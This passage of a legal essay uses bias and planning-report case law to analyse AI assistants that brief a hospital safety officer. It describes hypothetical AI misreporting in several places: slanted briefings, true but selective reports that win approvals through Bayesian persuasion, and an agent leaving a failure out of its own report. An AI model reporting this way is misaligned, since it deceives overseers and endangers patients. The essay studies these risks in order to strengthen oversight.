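The High Court restored the licence because Miasi's role had been peripheral. Two other officials had decided what to recommend, and Miasi had only arranged for a draft that followed their instructions. Chief Justice Gleeson said that it must matter whether the person with the shares was the typist or the head of the department. He contrasted *Baker* (1999), in which a junior Canadian immigration officer had written hostile notes about an applicant and a senior officer had acted on them. The Supreme Court of Canada set that decision aside because the junior officer, who had "such a central role", had not appeared impartial.

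Justice McHugh identified three things to examine when an advisor has an interest in the outcome: the nature of the interest, the part the advisor played, and how independently the decision-maker acted. The mines minister showed considerable independence, having spent six weeks on the matter, met officials and a government lawyer, and considered submissions from the rival applicants.

The magistrates in *Sussex Justices*, like the minister, had reached their own view, yet their decision was set aside and the minister's stood. The best explanation is that an outsider could not know what had happened in the magistrates' room, while unchallenged evidence showed exactly what Miasi had done. McHugh noted that an inference of bias is easier to draw when nobody knows how a decision was made. Anyone who relies on an AI advisor without keeping a record of its instructions and the material it read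 is therefore more exposed to that inference.

Justice Kirby dissented, arguing that the general impression events make on the public matters more than a lawyer's fine analysis of who did what. That approach would protect public confidence better, but it could invalidate many sound decisions. As three of the majority judges pointed out, people who supply information to decision-makers often have an interest in the outcome. The rival applicants did, and nobody objected to the minister reading what they sent. Those judges left open what should happen when an interested official slants a briefing paper, calling it "a large question".

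An advisor's interest need not be financial. *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015), a High Court of Australia case, concerned a council panel's order to destroy a dog that had injured someone's finger. Kirsten Hughes, a council officer, had directed the investigation, decided on the charges, instructed the lawyers who prosecuted the owner, and arranged the panel's hearing. She then sat on the panel, played a major part in its discussion, and drafted its reasons. The council argued that a different panel member had made the decision.

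The High Court of Australia unanimously quashed the decision, although Hughes stood to gain nothing and the owner was no longer arguing that Hughes had prejudged the question. The Australian Government Solicitor's *High Court rules on apprehended bias* (2015) describes the problem as an "incompatibility of roles" between prosecutor and decision-maker. Even an honest person who has spent months building a case may want it to succeed, and may sway the other decision-makers.

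### Material that the reviewer should not have seen

The High Court of Australia's *CNY17 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) is a closer analogy to an AI briefing than those cases, because the objection was to material a department gave an otherwise impartial reviewer rather than to a person.

An official refused a protection visa to a man who had reached Australia by boat. The Immigration Assessment Authority, an independent review body, then had to review the refusal. It normally did this on paper, without interviewing the applicant. By law, the head of the immigration department had to send the Authority any material the department thought relevant, and the Authority had to consider it.

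The department's package included 48 pages about the man's conduct in detention. They referred to a history of "aggressive and/or challenging behaviour", an investigation into a "riot" and an interview with a national security team. One entry recorded that the man was "no longer of interest to Det Intel", without explaining what that meant. None of this was relevant to whether he needed protection. The man had disclosed a conviction for breaking a window and pending charges for spitting at a guard and breaking another window, but he did not know about the 48 pages. The Authority upheld the refusal and did not mention the pages in its reasons.

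Three of the five judges found apprehended bias. Justices Nettle and Gordon relied on four features in combination: the department had labelled the material relevant, the Authority had to consider it, it was prejudicial, and the man could not see it. They thought it did not matter that officials routinely set irrelevant material aside, because material they have read can still prejudice them subconsciously.

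Justice Edelman agreed and added that the pages made up a very large part of the file. A judge with secure tenure might withstand pressure from senior officials better than the Authority, which was part of the same executive government. The Authority also never stated in its reasons that it had given the pages no weight, an omission Edelman called a "deafening silence".

Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gageler dissented, though they agreed that even a professional is not "a passionless thinking machine" and that discarded information can still have a subconscious effect. They accepted an earlier ruling that a reviewer might be unable to put a charge of serious sexual assault out of mind. But they did not find these 48 pages shocking enough to have that effect, particularly as the man had disclosed the main incidents himself. Because the Authority's reasons did not mention the pages, they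 inferred that it had looked at them and consciously discarded them.

The majority and the dissent disagreed about how prejudicial material has to be before a professional can no longer put it aside, and on that point the experiments support the majority. Mere numbers influenced experienced lawyers in the dice experiment, whereas the dissent assumed that information has to be appalling to affect someone who is trying to ignore it. Higgins and Levy describe a similar result from the study of US federal magistrate judges. Some of the judges learned that the defendant had asked for dismissal on the ground that the claim was below the court's $75,000 minimum, although the injuries were plainly worth far more. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the rest.

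There is also some evidence that professionals can correct for a bias they can see. In another experiment that Higgins and Levy discuss, subliminal cues about a defendant's race influenced 133 American judges. When the researchers stated the race openly, white judges treated black and white defendants alike. The judges may have guessed what the researchers were studying, and they would not have that hint in court. But the result suggests that a reviewer should identify the objectionable material and explain why it doesn't count, which the Authority had not done.

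As a different safeguard, Nettle and Gordon suggested inviting the applicant to comment on the material. Administrative Law Matters' *Silence and Bias*, a commentary on the case, points out that this might only draw more attention to the material. It also questions whether bias was the right label, because the rule against bias normally deals with attitudes a decision-maker already holds, and here most of the fault lay with the department that prepared the file.

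That criticism also applies to AI advisors. Suppose the hospital's assistant adds to its briefing that the chief executive has promised the release by Friday, and that the officer refused two changes last month that later proved safe. Neither fact makes this change safer, but both push the officer towards approval. All four features that Nettle and Gordon identified are present. The assistant has presented the facts as relevant, the officer is expected to read the briefing, the facts count against refusal, and the patients who depend on a refusal will never see them. It would be strange to respond only by questioning the officer's impartiality, when the hospital could also stop the assistant from including such facts.

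### A conviction before the closing arguments

In September 2025, a court in Cali, Colombia, was about to hear closing arguments in the trial of a man accused of sexual offences. His lawyers opened the court's digital file to prepare and found a judgment that convicted him and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. It had the judge's signature and described the closing hearings as if they had already taken place. The lawyers asked the judge to step aside. The judge refused, saying that an employee had uploaded a draft by mistake and that the draft was only waiting for the closing arguments.

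A chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court, the Sala de Decisión de Tutelas N.º 2, disagreed in *STP21973-2025* (2025). It held that a reasoned conviction written before the defence had finished gave a reasonable observer well-founded doubts about the judge's impartiality. It also inferred that the judge had probably made up their mind. It moved the case to another judge, even though that judge had not heard the witnesses.

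The draft also contained what looked like an unedited chatbot reply. It came after the transcript of the alleged victim's testimony. The reply thanked the user for sharing the testimony, assessed how useful it would be for a conviction, and offered to help write the reasons for the judgment. The chamber called the focus on conviction the most surprising part. It urged the Cali court to follow the Colombian rules that prohibit AI from replacing a judge's assessment of the evidence.

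The chamber's ruling on impartiality rested on the premature conviction. It dealt with the AI passage separately, without knowing whether the final judgment would have included it, so the case is not authority that using AI makes a judge appear biased. The result would presumably have been the same if an employee had written the whole draft.

The file did not contain the request that produced the chatbot's reply, but somebody had most likely asked how the testimony could support a conviction. An assistant given such a request can produce a one-sided analysis even if it has no stake in the outcome. If the team behind a software change asks the hospital's assistant to "summarise the case for approval", the officer needs to know that this was the request.

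### When the briefing and the work come from the same source

The safety officer gains nothing from an unsafe approval, so any appearance of bias must come through the assistant. Suppose first that one company developed both the assistant and the agent that proposed the change. The interest to identify under *Ebner*'s first step is the company's commercial interest in selling the agent, which is worth more to hospitals if they approve its changes.

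The second step is harder to establish because the assistant owns no shares, and a general wish for revenue does not change what a briefing says. The connection has to depend on something the company did, such as training the assistant on how often officers accept its recommendations or instructing it to avoid alarming them. The company also has a strong opposing interest in avoiding a fatal overdose. Without evidence of how the interest in revenue could affect the briefing, a shared developer looks more like the shares that the official's son owned in *Hot Holdings*. However, the hospital usually can't inspect the training, so McHugh's point about unknown mechanics applies. A cautious hospital could reasonably ask the company to rule out such influences before trusting the briefing.

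The connection is closer when the agent and the assistant are the same model. *Isbester* is then the better comparison, because the concern is that the model is marking its own work. But a model may have no equivalent of Hughes's wish to see a case succeed, so the hospital should look at how it behaves. In the grading tests described earlier, the newer Claude models barely favoured work labelled as Claude's, so there is little evidence of favouritism.

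Shared blind spots are a more convincing reason for concern, though they do not fit easily into the law of bias. Two doctors who learned the same mistake at medical school are not biased in each other's favour, but a patient is badly protected if one reviews the other's prescription.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose an assistant built on an unrelated model would raise a concern about 80% of unsafe changes and 10% of safe ones. A briefing with no concerns is then 4.5 times as likely for a safe change as for an unsafe one (90% against 20%). Such a briefing raises the officer's odds that the change is safe from 4:1 to 18:1, or about 95%, which is enough to approve. Now suppose an assistant built on the agent's own model raises a concern about only 40% of unsafe changes, because it overlooks much of what the agent overlooked. A briefing with no concerns is then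 only 1.5 times as likely for a safe change (90% against 60%). The officer should be about 86% sure and should not approve, even if the two briefings are word-for-word identical.

The conflict is clearest when the agent writes the briefing in the same session in which it did the work, because it still has its own account of the task and any instruction it received to finish it. Even so, this can be less misleading than a hidden connection, provided the briefing is headed "The agent's case for approval". Officers know how to read advocacy, much as the mines minister knew how to read the applicants' submissions, but a briefing that looks neutral is more dangerous because they have no reason to discount it.

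McHugh's other two questions, how central the advisor's role was and how independently the decision-maker acted, are easier to answer. An assistant that writes the only page the officer reads has a central role, like the junior officer in *Baker*, while one that only corrects the spelling in a pharmacist's report has a peripheral role. An officer who opens the test logs, questions the pharmacist and sometimes refuses changes acts more independently than one who reads the page and signs.

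Disclosing the connection would help, but less than it does in court. A party to a lawsuit who learns of a conflict can object, and usually loses the right to complain later if they don't. The hospital's patients can't object to a briefing they don't know about, and although the officer can, general warnings have done little to protect people in experiments. Having an unrelated model or a person write the briefing would be better. The hospital can make that change before anyone approves anything because, as Nettle and Gordon stressed in *CNY17*, apprehended bias does not depend on what the decision-maker eventually decides.

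### An observer that judges invented

Judgments about apparent bias rely on a hypothetical fair-minded observer. Higgins and Levy argue that judges use this figure to present their own opinions as the public's. The judge accused of bias often rules on the objection, which they compare to "a puppet master asking the puppet what they think about their master". They add that nobody has measured public opinion on when judges should step aside.

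Judges have also assumed that the observer knows things most people don't, including the rules on security for costs in an English case and the difference between general and special retainers in an Australian one. Before *Porter*, the House of Lords had dispensed with the observer, reasoning that the court could stand in for the reasonable person. Some scholars think judges still do this but attribute their conclusions to the observer.

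*CNY17* gives the critics good evidence. Nine judges in three courts considered whether a fair-minded observer might fear bias. Five thought not, and the man won only because three of the other four formed the majority in the High Court. If judges with such similar training imagine such different observers, imagining one does little to settle the question.

Another criticism is that the observer knows too little psychology. In *Locabail* (2000), the English Court of Appeal could not conceive of circumstances in which a judge's ethnic origin, gender or age could be a valid basis for an objection. Higgins and Levy cite research suggesting that some such characteristics do affect decisions. They also see no psychological basis for distinguishing between a judge who criticises a witness intemperately and one who expresses the same view in measured language. Either judge may then favour evidence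 that confirms that view.

One answer from defenders of the test is that judges have begun to assume the observer knows some psychology. In *CNY17*, Edelman's observer knows that unconscious likes, dislikes and habits affect decisions, and even the dissenters' observer accepts that discarded information can linger. This is progress, but the dissent shows that an observer can accept the general idea and still misunderstand how such influences work.

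Despite the criticism, the test is also useful in practice. Higgins and Levy themselves describe it as a pragmatic stand-in for actual bias, which courts can rarely detect. It will sometimes condemn an impartial judge or clear a biased one, but the alternative is to prove what the judge was thinking. The test also lets a judge step aside without admitting bias. Similarly, an officer is more likely to accept that people could reasonably worry about a briefing than to accept having been manipulated by it.

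Real public opinion would not obviously be a better guide. Many people know little about how courts work, and a survey might find only blanket suspicion or trust. The fiction at least requires judges to explain which facts would worry a sensible person. Kiefel and Gageler repeated an older formula that what counts is "the court's view of the public's view, not the court's own view". This constrains judges only a little, but a judge who takes it seriously will sometimes reach a different conclusion than their own view would have led them to.

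Higgins and Levy would replace much of the test with a code listing situations in which judges should or should not sit. The list would be based on legal policy, measured public opinion and research on decision-making, with new procedures for borderline cases. This seems an even better idea for AI advisors than for judges, because the same assistant may write thousands of briefings under the same arrangement, while a judge's friendship with a witness may be unique. The hospital can therefore write a rule such as "no model briefs the officer on its own work" and find out whether the rule helps catch more unsafe changes.

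### What should the observer know about AI?

An observer who knew nothing about AI would be of little use, since they might find every AI briefing sinister or assume that a computer can't be biased because it has no feelings. But one who understood everything about the model would in effect be an expert witness.

Australian law suggests a sensible middle course, in which the observer has a broad knowledge of the material facts but no detailed knowledge of the law or of the decision-maker's character and ability. Where the legal scheme is complicated, as in *CNY17*, the observer also understands its key elements. By analogy, the observer of an AI-assisted decision should know who built the assistant, who wrote its instructions, whether it was reviewing its own work, what material it read, and what else the officer looked at. They don't need to know how the model works internally.

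The observer should also know how people respond to AI advice, because the logical connection in *Ebner*'s second step often depends on it. For example, they would not assume that experience or confidence makes a professional immune to a wrong suggestion. The hospital couldn't answer the objection by insisting that this officer is unusually strong-minded, because the observer does not know the officer's character.

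A reasonable observer would consider a developer's published evidence that its model barely favours its own work. But the evidence has to cover the task in question. A test for favouritism, for instance, does not measure shared blind spots. The observer should also know who ran the test, because a developer has a conflict of interest when it offers reassurance about its own model.

Even a well-informed observer looks for a reason to doubt someone's impartiality. An assistant from an unrelated company, with neutral instructions and no stake in the release, would give the observer no such reason. It could still fail to mention in the briefing that the children's tests are missing, and the officer would be no better informed than if the assistant had left this out deliberately.

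## When does an incomplete or one-sided briefing invalidate a decision?

English courts also have a test, developed in planning disputes, for judging the briefing itself, regardless of who wrote it or why. A committee of elected councillors usually decides whether a controversial building project can go ahead, after a professional planning officer writes them a report that summarises the evidence and recommends a decision. Opponents who lose can ask a court to set the permission aside because the report misled the committee. The councillors are in much the same position as the hospital's safety officer, since they have the power to refuse but rely mainly on the report for what they know.

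### Reading the report fairly and as a whole

The test goes back to the Court of Appeal's decision in *Oxton Farms & Anor v Selby District Council* (1997). Landowners challenged a 13-page report that recommended letting a developer build 23 houses on the edge of Tadcaster, and lost. Lord Justice Judge explained that such a challenge will not normally succeed unless the report's overall effect "significantly misleads the committee about material matters" and nobody corrects it before the vote. A planning officer does not have to repeat every relevant fact.

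Courts now usually quote the version of the test in the Court of Appeal's *Mansell v Tonbridge And Malling Borough Council* (2017). Lord Justice Lindblom wrote that judges should read a report as a whole and with "reasonable benevolence", because officers write for councillors who know the area. The decision is unlawful only if the report misled councillors on something that bore on their decision, the error went uncorrected, and the decision "would or might have been different" without the flawed advice.

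Courts also assume that councillors who followed a recommendation relied on the advice in the report, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This means nobody has to work out what each councillor was thinking. The hospital could make the same assumption and treat a serious defect in a briefing as a defect in the approval that followed it.

The challenge in *Mansell* failed too. A neighbour had objected to four new houses, and the most senior of the three judges complained that part of the argument depended on a "minute legalistic dissection" of the report.

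Successful challenges tend to involve more substantial faults. TLT's *Court flags 'misleading' planning report* describes a case in which an officer's report left out two countryside policies. The council argued that a neighbourhood policy in the report covered the same issues, but the judge found the missing policies directly relevant and perhaps stricter. An assistant would mislead the safety officer in the same way if it reported an easier safety test in place of the one the hospital requires.

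A report can also include the right facts but omit how much weight they should carry. Local Government Lawyer's *Court quashes grant of planning permission for 73 homes* reports that an officer in Guildford told councillors to weigh the harm to a historic manor's setting against the benefits of new housing. The officer named the relevant statute but did not explain that it requires councillors to give such harm "considerable importance and weight". If a briefing frames the safety officer's decision as "a small risk" against quicker alerts, it has the same flaw unless it mentions how heavily the hospital weighs unsafe approvals.

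### An omission that did not matter and one that did

Two recent cases show when an incomplete or one-sided briefing invalidates a decision. In *Hilltop Experiences Limited v Norfolk County Council* (Court of Appeal, 2026), the council had approved a recycling centre in a protected landscape. Local policy allowed harmful development there only if no less harmful site was available. The officers' report did not mention a quarry about 600 metres away, outside the protected area, whose owner had expressed interest. The case officer had confused it with a different quarry.

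The challenge failed because the officers had disclosed the gap in their report. They told councillors that they could not "categorically say" that no suitable site existed outside the protected landscape. They also criticised the search for alternatives as out of date and counted this against the proposal, but recommended approval because the area needed the centre. The councillors had therefore already allowed for the possibility of a better site.

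That reasoning is a little generous to the council. A particular quarry with an interested owner is stronger evidence than a general possibility, and the officers themselves had called the decision "finely balanced". But the councillors at least knew what information they lacked, and could have asked for a new search before voting.

The councillors in *Guardians of Whitewebbs Park CIC v London Borough of Enfield* (High Court, 2026) had no such chance. Tottenham Hotspur wanted to build a women's and girls' training academy on protected Green Belt land in north London. Officers listed a 33% gain in wildlife habitat among the benefits. The legal minimum was 10%, and the council's own consultant ecologist, Giles Sutton, had advised that the project might not reach even that. He thought the club had misclassified the existing woodland.

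Sutton had also written that this was not an objection to the application "as such", because the club could later make up any shortfall by paying for habitat elsewhere. The officers' report told councillors that an unnamed "Ecology Officer" had no objection, and gave the 33% figure without mentioning the disagreement. On the day of the meeting, Sutton emailed the council to complain that the report did not reflect the advice. Nobody replied, and the committee approved the project by seven votes to four, with one abstention.

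The judge found that the council had misled the committee by "salami slicing" Sutton's advice, using the convenient parts and concealing the rest. The result could well have been different if councillors had known of the disagreement. The court must withhold a remedy when the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway, but the judge was not persuaded that it would have been. Solicitors Journal's *Guardians of Whitewebbs Park v Enfield* reports that the court quashed the permission.

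The source of a doubt is evidence, as well as its content. The club had argued that Sutton's views added nothing because campaigners had already submitted a report by another ecologist with similar doubts, but councillors can discount an expert hired by opponents more easily than their own. Similarly, if a ward pharmacist and the hospital's own testing team both distrust a change, a briefing that mentions only the pharmacist leaves out something important.

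### True statements that mislead

"No objection" was literally accurate, as was "no comments received" in *Loader v Rother District Council* (2016), which the Court of Appeal discussed in the Norfolk case. The council in *Loader* had emailed a former adviser to the Victorian Society, a heritage charity, about a development near listed buildings. An automatic reply gave a different address, but the council never wrote to it. Officers then told the committee that the society had made no comments, although it had objected to an earlier version and did not know about the new one. The court set aside the planning permission.

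Estates Gazette's *Lyndon-Stanford v Mid Suffolk District Council* describes a similar problem. The owner of a castle wanted to buy and restore neighbouring barns that their owners planned to turn into houses. The report noted that the castle's owner had received several offers of the barns but had not committed to buying them. It did not mention that the last alleged offer was ten years old, and this omission changed how a reader would understand the statement about the offers.

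An AI assistant could easily write "The children's ward has raised no concerns" when nobody had asked the ward, or "No failures in dose testing" when the last dose test was three versions ago. Both statements would be true, so a fact-checker who compared them with the records would find no errors.

Choosing among several honest briefings can also mislead. In Enfield, the council commissioned another review after Sutton's advice proved unhelpful. The club paid for the review, which endorsed the club's figures without mentioning Sutton. The judge found that the council had used this review to sideline Sutton's objection. Getting a second opinion is sensible, but readers need to know about the first one.

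A team can easily ask an AI assistant for another opinion. In the earlier example, an assistant raised a concern about 80% of unsafe changes and 10% of safe ones, so one briefing without concerns left the officer about 95% sure that the change was safe. Now suppose the team generates up to five briefings and submits the first one without concerns. If each attempt is independent, 67% of unsafe changes and practically all safe ones will get a briefing without concerns. The officer should then be only about 86% sure, which is not enough to approve. The effect would be smaller in practice because the same model would often repeat its own judgment, but the officer cannot allow for it without knowing how many attempts there were.

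### Facts that a minister must have

Australian law covers some of the same cases on different grounds. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), a commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to a trust for its traditional Aboriginal owners. The law required the commissioner to comment on any harm the grant might do to others. The mining company Peko had been vague about the location of Ranger 68, a valuable uranium deposit, so the commissioner underestimated the harm to the company.

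Peko then told the government exactly where the deposit was. After two changes of minister, the department gave the new minister a summary of outstanding land claims that mentioned neither the deposit nor Peko's correction. The minister approved the grant, and the High Court of Australia unanimously ruled against the minister.

The legislation implicitly required the minister to consider harm to others, and the court held that the minister therefore had to consider up-to-date information about that harm. Justice Brennan said a decision-maker must bear in mind "the salient facts which gave shape and substance to the matter". Omitting a trivial fact doesn't invalidate a decision, and courts generally let the minister decide how much weight to give each fact.

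This rule is narrower than the English test because it covers only matters that the law obliges a decision-maker to consider. It is also stricter, because nobody has to show that the summary gave a false impression or that anyone was at fault. It is enough that a significant fact never reached the person who had to consider it.

The hospital could borrow this approach by listing a few facts that the safety officer must always have, such as the test results for children and any recent overdose reports. An approval would not count if the briefing omitted any of them, however balanced the rest was. The list would catch only the gaps that someone had anticipated, so the hospital would still need the broader English test for the others.

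None of this requires decision-makers to read everything. *Peko-Wallsend* accepted that a minister can reasonably rely on a summary, and AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* points out that ministers could not personally read all the material for their many decisions. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered how far a minister can rely on a summary. Joseph McQueen, an American whose visa the government had cancelled, asked the minister to reverse the cancellation. The minister received 213 pages of letters, certificates and other material, but read only the department's 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing.

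Two lower courts held that the minister should have read what McQueen and his supporters had written. One observed that a plea in a person's own handwriting can make a different impression from an official's account of it. The High Court of Australia did not doubt this, but it allowed the minister's appeal because it did not think the minister had broken the law.

That is a workable rule for a government department, provided that the summary is accurate. But it leaves a gap that matters for oversight, because an accurate summary can still understate a warning. If a pharmacist writes "This nearly killed someone" and the assistant reports that "a pharmacist raised a query about dosing", the officer has the fact but may not realise how serious it is.

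### When nobody speaks for the other side

Planning committees hear from objectors before they vote, but the hospital's officer may hear only from the assistant, which is closer to a hearing where one side is absent. English judges sometimes hold such hearings in urgent cases, such as when someone asks them to freeze an opponent's bank account before the opponent can empty it. The party who appears must give *full and frank disclosure*, which means telling the judge everything material, including the facts and arguments the absent opponent would have raised.

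The classic authority is *R v Kensington Income Tax Commissioners* (1917). The Princess de Polignac asked for an order to stop the tax authorities from assessing her, but withheld facts about her connection with a house in London. Because of this, the courts refused the order and did not decide whether she was right about the tax.

Later cases clarified the duty. In *Brink's Mat Ltd v Elcombe* (1988), the Court of Appeal explained that the duty covers facts the party would have discovered by making proper inquiries, and that the court decides which facts are material. A judge can cancel an order even if the party would have deserved it on the full facts, but an innocent omission does not always lead to cancellation. In *Siporex Trade v Comdel* (1986), the High Court in London held that a party must identify the crucial points for and against the application, and that giving the judge a pile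 of documents containing those points is not enough.

The duty of full and frank disclosure fits an AI briefing better than the planning test does. The planning test is whether a report gave a false impression, while the duty requires the advisor to look for the case against its own recommendation. The hospital's assistant would have to check whether anyone had tested children's doses, then put the answer where the officer would see it. A link to 600 pages of logs would not be enough. The judge in the castle case similarly held that a defective report is not saved merely because councillors could have inspected the underlying documents themselves.

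The duty works in court partly because a party who breaks it may lose the order and have to pay the other side's costs. An assistant can't be penalized this way, but the hospital could penalize the team behind the change by cancelling an approval whenever the briefing turns out to have omitted a material fact. The team would then have a reason to make the assistant look for bad news. Cancelling an approval can be dangerous once the new software is in use, so the rule would need exceptions.

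### How far true reports can move a careful reader

A selective advisor can sway even a reader who knows it is selective, as Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their main example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out and must report the result truthfully. With the right choice of investigation, the prosecutor can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

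The dose checker works the same way. Suppose the officer has 900 changes to decide, of which 720 are safe and 180 are unsafe, which matches the usual 80%. The assistant wants approvals. It therefore reports "pass" for every safe change and for a share *q* of the unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the officer's confidence after a "pass" is:

probability of safe, given "pass" = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2*q*)

This equals 90%, the hospital's bar for approval, when *q* is 4/9. The officer then approves all 720 safe changes and 80 of the 180 unsafe ones. That is 800 approvals, or about 89% of all changes, and one in ten of the approved changes is unsafe.

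The assistant can do this without lying. Suppose 80 of the unsafe changes are dangerous only to children. If the assistant runs and reports only the tests on adult doses, it can truthfully say that all 800 "passed every test listed."

No other way of reporting would get more approvals from this officer. Because 80% of the 900 changes are safe, the officer's confidence that a change is safe must average 80% across all of them. The officer approves a change only when at least 90% confident, so the share of approvals can't exceed 0.8 ÷ 0.9, which is again about 89%.

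The table compares this with other ways of reporting. It counts each unsafe approval as nine units of harm and each needless refusal as one.

| What the assistant does | Changes approved | Unsafe changes approved | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no briefing | 0 | 0 | 720 |
| Discloses everything | 720 (80%) | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 4 in 9 unsafe changes, and the officer knows | 800 (89%) | 80 | 720 |
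| Passes every change, and the officer believes "pass" means safe | 900 (100%) | 180 | 1,620 |

When the assistant chooses its reports to best serve its own interests, the hospital does no better than if the officer had received no briefing and refused everything. The officer has the odds right and decides rationally each time, but all the benefit of the information goes to the side that wants approvals.

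The result depends on several assumptions. The officer knows the share of safe changes and the assistant's method of reporting, reasons by Bayes' rule, has no other source of information, and approves at exactly 90%. The assistant can tell which changes are unsafe, aims only to get approvals, and is committed to its method in advance. The last assumption is more realistic for software than for people, because a developer can fix how an assistant reports before it receives any change.

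Assuming that the officer knows the method is much less realistic. The officer decides based on what they *believe* the assistant leaves out, but the harm depends on what it actually leaves out. An officer who thinks that "pass" means fully tested will approve everything, and the harm more than doubles. An officer who suspects the worst will assume that the assistant passes every change, learn nothing from it, and refuse all 720 safe changes. Even an honest assistant would then be useless unless it could prove its honesty.

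In theory, an officer should treat a missing test result as bad news, since an assistant that wanted approval would have included a good one. People don't do this enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran experiments in which some participants could disclose or withhold a score. The withheld scores tended to be low, but the participants who had to guess them guessed too high. An officer's task is harder, because these participants knew that a score was missing and an officer may not.

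The hospital can respond by raising the required confidence to 95% whenever the briefing comes from this assistant. The assistant can then pass only 4 in 19 unsafe changes, or about 38 of the 180, and harm falls from 720 to about 341. This works only if whoever designs the assistant knows about the higher threshold and adapts to it; otherwise the officer refuses every change.

The model also shows a limit of the planning test. An officer who knows that the assistant reports only adult tests has not been misled, and neither were the Norfolk councillors, who knew that better sites might exist. A court would therefore probably uphold both decisions, yet in the model the briefing doesn't help the hospital. Telling the officer about the gap prevents a false impression, but somebody still has to test the children's doses.

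### What AI summaries and reports leave out

The assistant in the model aims to get approvals, but ordinary summaries can mislead without any such aim. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models often dropped the limits on a finding, for example by turning a result about patients in one study into a claim about patients in general. In a direct comparison, the odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made these broad claims more likely.

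Leaving out which patients a result applies to is particularly dangerous for a safety officer. If an AI advisor shortens "caught 97% of dangerous doses in adult patients" to "catches 97% of dangerous doses", it omits the information that should have stopped the officer's approval.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), by Abeer Alessa and colleagues, examined changes of tone when models summarised texts such as product reviews. More than a fifth of the summaries gave a more positive, negative or neutral impression than the original. Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, so the rates may have changed, but the studies still show that a summary can shift a reader's impression when nobody has asked for a slant.

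An agent's report on its own work could also mislead by omission. If the agent could not find the children's test data, finished the rest and left the problem out of its report, the report would be the same kind of briefing that misled the councillors in Enfield. Anthropic's classifier for false reports would probably miss it, because nothing in the report would contradict what the agent had done.

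A careful investigator could find all these omissions by checking records such as an original text or a log. Some software, however, prevents the missing material from being created at all. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes eCAT, a program (not a language model) that US disability examiners must use when they first decide a claim. It takes examiners through a fixed series of screens and turns their answers into the official explanation of the decision. If the screens leave no room for a legally permitted line of reasoning, that reasoning does not appear in the explanation, and a court that reviews the case has no reason to ask why it is missing.

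Talbert's example of this is suggestive but not conclusive. The Social Security Administration changed eCAT so that examiners could not "inadvertently" use a particular rule to decide a claim. The change may only have prevented mistakes, and Talbert does not identify anyone who received a wrong decision as a result.

Removing an option altogether has a clearer effect. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses software that recommends whether to detain people. After the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, releases fell by half, according to one study that Talbert cites. Officials may have been under pressure to detain more people, so the change may not have caused the whole drop.

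This kind of design would make the English test ineffective in practice. The campaigners in Enfield won because Sutton had put the advice in writing and they obtained it through requests for environmental information. If the council had used a form with no space for an ecologist's doubts, the campaigners might have found no record of them.

### Every summary leaves something out

One objection is that this standard is impossible to meet. A one-page briefing on 600 pages of logs omits nearly everything, and after a disaster someone will find a missing fact that looks important.

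Courts accept that a briefing can leave things out. In the castle case, the judge said that deciding how much to include is part of a planning officer's expertise, because too much detail burdens the committee. An omission matters only if the omitted fact was material, which can be calculated for the dose checker.

Suppose the briefing leaves the officer 98% sure that a change is safe, or odds of 49 to 1, and approval requires odds of at least 9 to 1. An omitted fact would have changed the decision only if it was at least 5.4 times as likely to occur with an unsafe change as with a safe one. If the briefing leaves the officer only 91% sure, a fact that is 1.13 times as likely would be enough. Small omissions therefore matter more when the decision is close, as it was in Enfield.

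Several minor omissions can also add up. Ten independent facts, each only 1.2 times as likely if the change is unsafe as if it is safe, together shift the odds by a factor of about 6.2, which is enough to stop the approval even at 98%. An assistant could defend each omission separately and still have misled the officer. *Oxton Farms* sensibly judges a report by its overall effect. Omissions that favour both sides about equally largely cancel out, so a briefing that consistently leaves out bad news is much worse than one that is merely short.

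If the briefing included everything, the officer would miss the important line among hundreds of others, and some of the extra material might be prejudicial, like the detention records in *CNY17*. If planning officers feared that courts would invalidate a decision over any gap, they would probably write longer reports that fewer councillors would finish.

Hindsight is a harder problem because the assistant has to choose what to include before anyone knows which fact will matter. It seems unfair to blame the assistant or its developer for failing to predict this, but a decision can be invalid even when nobody is to blame. The minister in *Peko-Wallsend* did nothing dishonest and still lost, because the decision was made without a fact it needed. If a briefing innocently omits the missing children's tests, the hospital should withdraw the approval and have the officer decide again, even though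 it may have no reason to blame anyone.

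## When has the human only signed what the machine decided?

A safety officer can receive a briefing that contains every material fact and still approve a change without really deciding on it. The officer might follow the assistant out of habit, or approve the change first and then let the assistant write the reasons. Courts dealt with decisions like this long before AI, in cases about ministers and boards who signed other people's conclusions.

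### Dictation, delegation and the duty to hear

Under the rule against *dictation*, a person with the power to decide must not simply do what somebody else wants, whether or not they were ordered to. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because the ministry's policy was not to release such land unless the agriculture minister dropped any objection. The English High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister, who could give the objection great weight, had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

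The hospital would create the same arrangement if it told the officer to approve every change the assistant rated below 5% risk. That policy might be sensible if the estimates were good enough. But the officer's signature would add nothing to the estimate, so the hospital shouldn't count it as a second check.

The rule against delegation prevents people from passing on a power the law gave them personally. British ministers have a wide exception. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal accepted that officials may decide in a minister's name, since no minister could do everything and ministers answer to Parliament for their officials. That reasoning is hard to apply to software, which is not part of any chain of responsibility.

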